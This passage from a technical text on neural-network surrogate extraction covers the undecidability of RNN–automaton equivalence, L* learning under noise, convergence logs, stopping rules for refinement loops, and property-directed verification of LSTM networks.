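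1. Build a network that simulates the machine while it reads a string of *a*s. When the signal is 0, the network gives "another *a*" and "end of string" a probability of one half each. When the signal is 1, it gives "end of string" a probability of about 0.73.
2. Build a second network that always gives both a probability of one half.
3. The two networks agree on every string exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm that could compare them would solve the halting problem.

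*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) replaces the second network with a one-state probabilistic automaton, so the problem is undecidable even for the smallest possible surrogate. No algorithm can compute a distance between network and automaton in every case either, because the distance is zero exactly when the two are equal. The argument also applies to networks that accept or reject strings. A network that accepts only when the signal is 1 rejects every string exactly when the machine never halts, so whether it is equivalent to the one-state DFA that rejects everything is also undecidable.

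The theorems assume one layer of ReLU units, rational weights with unlimited precision, and strings of any length. They also concern the whole family of networks, so a proof may still be possible for a particular network.

Finite precision removes the undecidability, because the proof needs unlimited digits in the network's state values to store the machine's memory. A network with 50 state values of 32 bits each has at most 2¹⁶⁰⁰ state vectors, so some DFA matches it exactly. This helps as little in practice as a transformer's limited context does. For example, if a network counts by adding 1 to a 32-bit floating-point number, the count stops rising at 16,777,216, so the network is a finite automaton with more than 16 million states.

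Limiting string length also makes the question decidable, but Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that it is still EXP-hard, so the worst cases take time exponential in the length of the problem's description. The description gives the limit in binary, so a limit of a million takes only 20 digits. With a one-letter alphabet and a limit of 1,000, one pass over the longest string answers the question. With larger alphabets, the number of strings is another obstacle.

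If a network's probabilities over all finite strings add up to 1, an algorithm can decide whether the network and the automaton ever differ by more than a chosen amount c on a single string. It lists strings until they account for at least 1 − c of each model's total probability. Any remaining string then has probability at most c under both models, so the two cannot differ by more than c on it. With a limit on string length, the problem is NP-hard, even at finite precision, since the network in the proof needs only two bits per value.

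Refinement loops for trees and automata therefore fail for different reasons. When a tree is extracted from a small feed-forward network, a solver can be a complete oracle, but usually no finite tree matches the network's boundary. A recurrent network at finite precision always has a matching DFA, but no practical oracle is complete.

### Which errors an automaton copies

If a network has learned a simple language imperfectly, a loop may recover the language, copy the mistakes as well, or do neither. In *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L\* Algorithm in Presence of Noise*, Ye, Khmelnitsky and colleagues (2024) tested this by generating random DFAs of 20 to 60 states and disturbing their answers in a known way. They ran Kearns and Vazirani's variant of L\* on the resulting noisy devices, with a random-sampling oracle and a limit of 250 rounds. They then estimated how often the clean DFA,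 the noisy device and the extracted DFA disagreed on random strings that averaged 99 letters.

| Noise | Clean DFA and device differ | Clean and extracted DFA differ | Device and extracted DFA differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped at random | 1% | 12.6% | 13.3% |
| Answers flipped at random | 0.25% | 0.33% | 0.57% |
| Answers flipped at random | 0.1% | 0.006% | 0.10% |
| Letters changed at random | 0.92% | 5.4% | 6.1% |
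| Letters changed at random | 0.079% | 0.002% | 0.082% |
| Extra strings accepted by a counter | 1.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| Extra strings accepted by a counter | 0.079% | 0.108% | 0.064% |

The learner smoothed out random noise when there was little of it. With 0.1 per cent of answers flipped, the extracted DFA was about 16 times closer to the clean DFA than the device was, but with 1 per cent flipped it was a bad copy of both. The smoothing stopped working at around 0.25 per cent for flipped answers, and between 0.1 and 0.5 per cent for changed letters.

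With counter noise, each letter raises or lowers a running total by a fixed amount, and the device also accepts every string whose total is zero or less. The extracted DFA was closer to the device than to the clean DFA at every noise level, so the learner was copying the noise, but it did so badly. In the last row, after up to 250 rounds of repair, the extracted DFA differed from the device on 0.064 per cent of strings, compared with 0.079 per cent for the clean DFA. In the row above, the clean DFA was closer to the device than the extracted DFA was.

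Ye and colleagues attribute the contrast to structure. They prove that randomly flipped answers almost surely form a language that no program can list, so there is no pattern for the automaton to pick up. Results from a fourth kind of noise fit this explanation. The device randomly accepted half of all strings that began with a forbidden sequence, and the extracted DFA was always slightly closer to the version that rejects them.

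None of these devices was a neural network. A network's mistakes come from fixed weights, so they probably resemble the counter noise more than random flips, and L\* will tend to add states to reproduce them.

The noisy languages are generally not regular, so the oracle rarely accepted a hypothesis and most runs used all 250 rounds. On average, the final DFAs had about twice as many states as the clean ones. Ye and colleagues shrank the DFAs by saving the hypothesis every ten rounds and returning the smallest saved one that was almost identical to the last. With 0.1 per cent of answers flipped, this cut the average from 67 states to 45 and kept the accuracy about the same. With 1 per cent flipped, the DFAs barely shrank.

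### A log that separates the cases

Nobody can tell from one successful repair whether a loop is converging, but a record of many rounds usually shows it. For each round, the log needs four entries:

- **Search effort.** The number of network runs before the search found the counterexample, and which search found it.
- **Surrogate size.** Leaves, rules or states, counted the same way throughout.
- **Fidelity on fresh data.** Agreement on inputs that the loop never uses for fitting.
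- **Old counterexamples broken.** The number of stored counterexamples that the new surrogate gets wrong.

The earlier examples with two numerical features show what the log looks like in different cases. In the two-pocket network, pocket P holds 5 per cent of inputs and pocket Q holds 2 per cent. The search draws inputs at random, and the table gives the average number of draws needed to find a counterexample.

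| Loop | Draws per counterexample | Size | Fidelity | Old counterexamples broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pockets, tree may grow | 14, 50, none found | 1, 2, 3 tests | 93%, 98%, 100% | none |
| Two pockets, each error stored as an exception | 50, 50, 50 | 2 tests and 1, 2, 3 exceptions | 98%, 98%, 98% | none |
| Two pockets, at most two tests | 50, 20, 50 | 2 tests | 98%, 95%, 98% | some at each switch |
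| Slanted boundary | 20, 200, 2,000 | 10, 100, 1,000 leaves | 95%, 99.5%, 99.95% | a few near the boundary |

The top row shows convergence, because counterexamples become much harder to find while the surrogate's size levels off. Storing exceptions leads to endless repairs, since the surrogate grows every round but counterexamples stay just as easy to find. When the tree is limited to two tests, the loop cycles. This is clear even without inspecting the tree, because the surrogate gets earlier counterexamples wrong again.

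With the slanted boundary, search effort rises a hundredfold and fidelity looks excellent, but the surrogate also grows a hundredfold, so the loop can seem to converge when it doesn't. Effort should therefore be compared with size. If a tenfold increase in search effort always requires ten times as many leaves, the surrogate is approximating the network without ever matching it, and the user has to decide what error is acceptable.

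With random sampling, the average effort to find a counterexample is 1 divided by the rate of disagreement, so effort and fidelity measure the same thing. When the search is guided, they are independent. A search that still finds counterexamples within seconds while fidelity stays at 99.9 per cent is finding errors in regions that the fidelity sample hardly covers. Something like this happened in Muškardin's run on the third Tomita grammar, where the effort peaked at the automaton that describes the language and then fell sharply. The hypothesis at such a peak is a good one to save, because the peak often marks the point where the surrogate has finished describing the task and starts describing the network's mistakes.

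The effort needed to find a counterexample varies widely between rounds, so an average over ten or so rounds is more reliable than a figure from one. If the models disagree on 2 per cent of inputs, a random search takes 50 draws on average, but about one search in ten succeeds within five draws and another one in ten takes more than 113. Effort figures collected after any change to the search settings can't be compared with earlier ones.

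A more direct test is to collect 20 counterexamples at once, repair the surrogate with one, and count how many of the other 19 the repair also corrects. For pocket Q, splitting the leaf at 0.03 would correct about 14 of them, whereas storing an exception would correct none. The test takes 20 searches instead of one, so it makes sense to run it every ten rounds or whenever the log is ambiguous. If repairs regularly correct none of the others, more rounds will only lengthen the list of exceptions.

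### Four ways to stop

| Rule | The loop stops when | What the user can then claim |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | rounds, time or size run out | nothing beyond a separate measurement of fidelity |
| Statistical bound | a large enough random sample contains no disagreement | disagreement is probably rare under that distribution |
| Solver proof | a solver shows that no counterexample exists | the models agree throughout the region checked |
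| Chosen property | the search settles one question about the network | an answer to that question |

A loop always needs a budget, because the other stopping rules may never take effect. Every hypothesis should be saved, since the last is often not the best. Ye and colleagues chose their limit by watching the error level off after about 250 rounds, which was possible only because they knew the clean DFA. With a real network, the limit has to be chosen from the log instead.

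The usual statistical rule works poorly in long loops because it requires more draws at each successive check, so a small disagreement that no repair can remove becomes more likely to fail the surrogate. With ε and δ both at 0.005, the first check takes 1,199 draws and the hundredth about 14,900. Suppose a network differs from the best readable surrogate on 0.1 per cent of inputs, within the tolerance of 0.5 per cent. That surrogate has about a 30 per cent chance of passing the first check, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing the hundredth. The loop then keeps adding states for errors the user had agreed to tolerate.

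A stopping rule should allow some disagreements, as Hong and colleagues' did with its limit of 30 in 600 sequences. If the surrogate and the original model disagree on ten of 10,000 fresh inputs, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 0.17 per cent. A loop that may make this check many times has to divide the permitted chance of error among the checks.

A solver proof is the only rule in the table that can establish exact agreement. If the surrogate class contains no exact match, however, the loop never stops, because there is always another counterexample. A tolerance on the network's score can solve this. For the slanted boundary, the score is x1 + x2 − 1, and the solver can check whether the tree ever gives the wrong answer where the score is more than 0.01 from zero. A staircase with 100 leaves passes, because the scores at its worst errors are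 exactly 0.01 from zero. The loop can then stop, and the two models differ only where the network's decision is close.

### Stopping when one property is settled

Often the user only needs to answer a question such as whether the network ever accepts a string that a specification forbids, and doesn't need a complete surrogate. Khmelnitsky and colleagues' property-directed verification stops as soon as it finds a forbidden string that the network accepts. It reports that the property holds if the hypothesis H accepts no forbidden string and random sampling finds no string that the network accepts and H rejects.

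The second result is valid even if H is a poor copy. H rejects every forbidden string that the network accepts, so the rate of violations can't exceed the rate at which the network accepts strings that H rejects. Sampling shows, with the chosen confidence, that this rate is below ε. Strings that H accepts and the network rejects don't affect the property, so the loop doesn't have to repair those disagreements.

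The experiment compared the method with random sampling alone and with extracting a full automaton before checking it. It used 30 LSTM networks, each trained on a random DFA, and 138 specifications, with a limit of ten minutes per run.

| Method | Average time | Network runs | Specifications with a mistake found | Average length of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 92 s | 286,063 | 122 | 111 letters |
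| Extract, then check | 444 s | 3,701,916 | 30 | 7 letters |
| Property-directed | 21 s | 28,318 | 109 | 11 letters |

The property-directed loop used a tenth of the network runs that sampling needed, and its final automata had 26 states on average, compared with 319 for full extraction. The mistakes it found in the network were also short enough to study. In 81 of the 109 cases, repeating a loop in the automaton produced a family of further mistakes. In one case, the network wrongly accepted every string made of 1 to 100 repetitions of *abce* followed by *e*. But random sampling found mistakes for 13 more specifications, so it is worth running as well if missing a violation would be serious.

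In a second experiment, seven networks had learned to recognise chains of contact between people, for tracing infections. The specification allowed only chains in which each person had met the next at some time. For each network, the property-directed loop found a forbidden two-person chain that the network accepted. This took 0.41 seconds on average, while full extraction took about 11 minutes. The loop's final automata all had two states.

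Those two-state automata answered the question, but they don't describe the networks well enough to serve as surrogates. Full extraction from the same networks produced automata with 36 to 328 states. Like the other learners, this loop is not guaranteed to end, so it also needs a budget. If the budget runs out, the property remains undecided.
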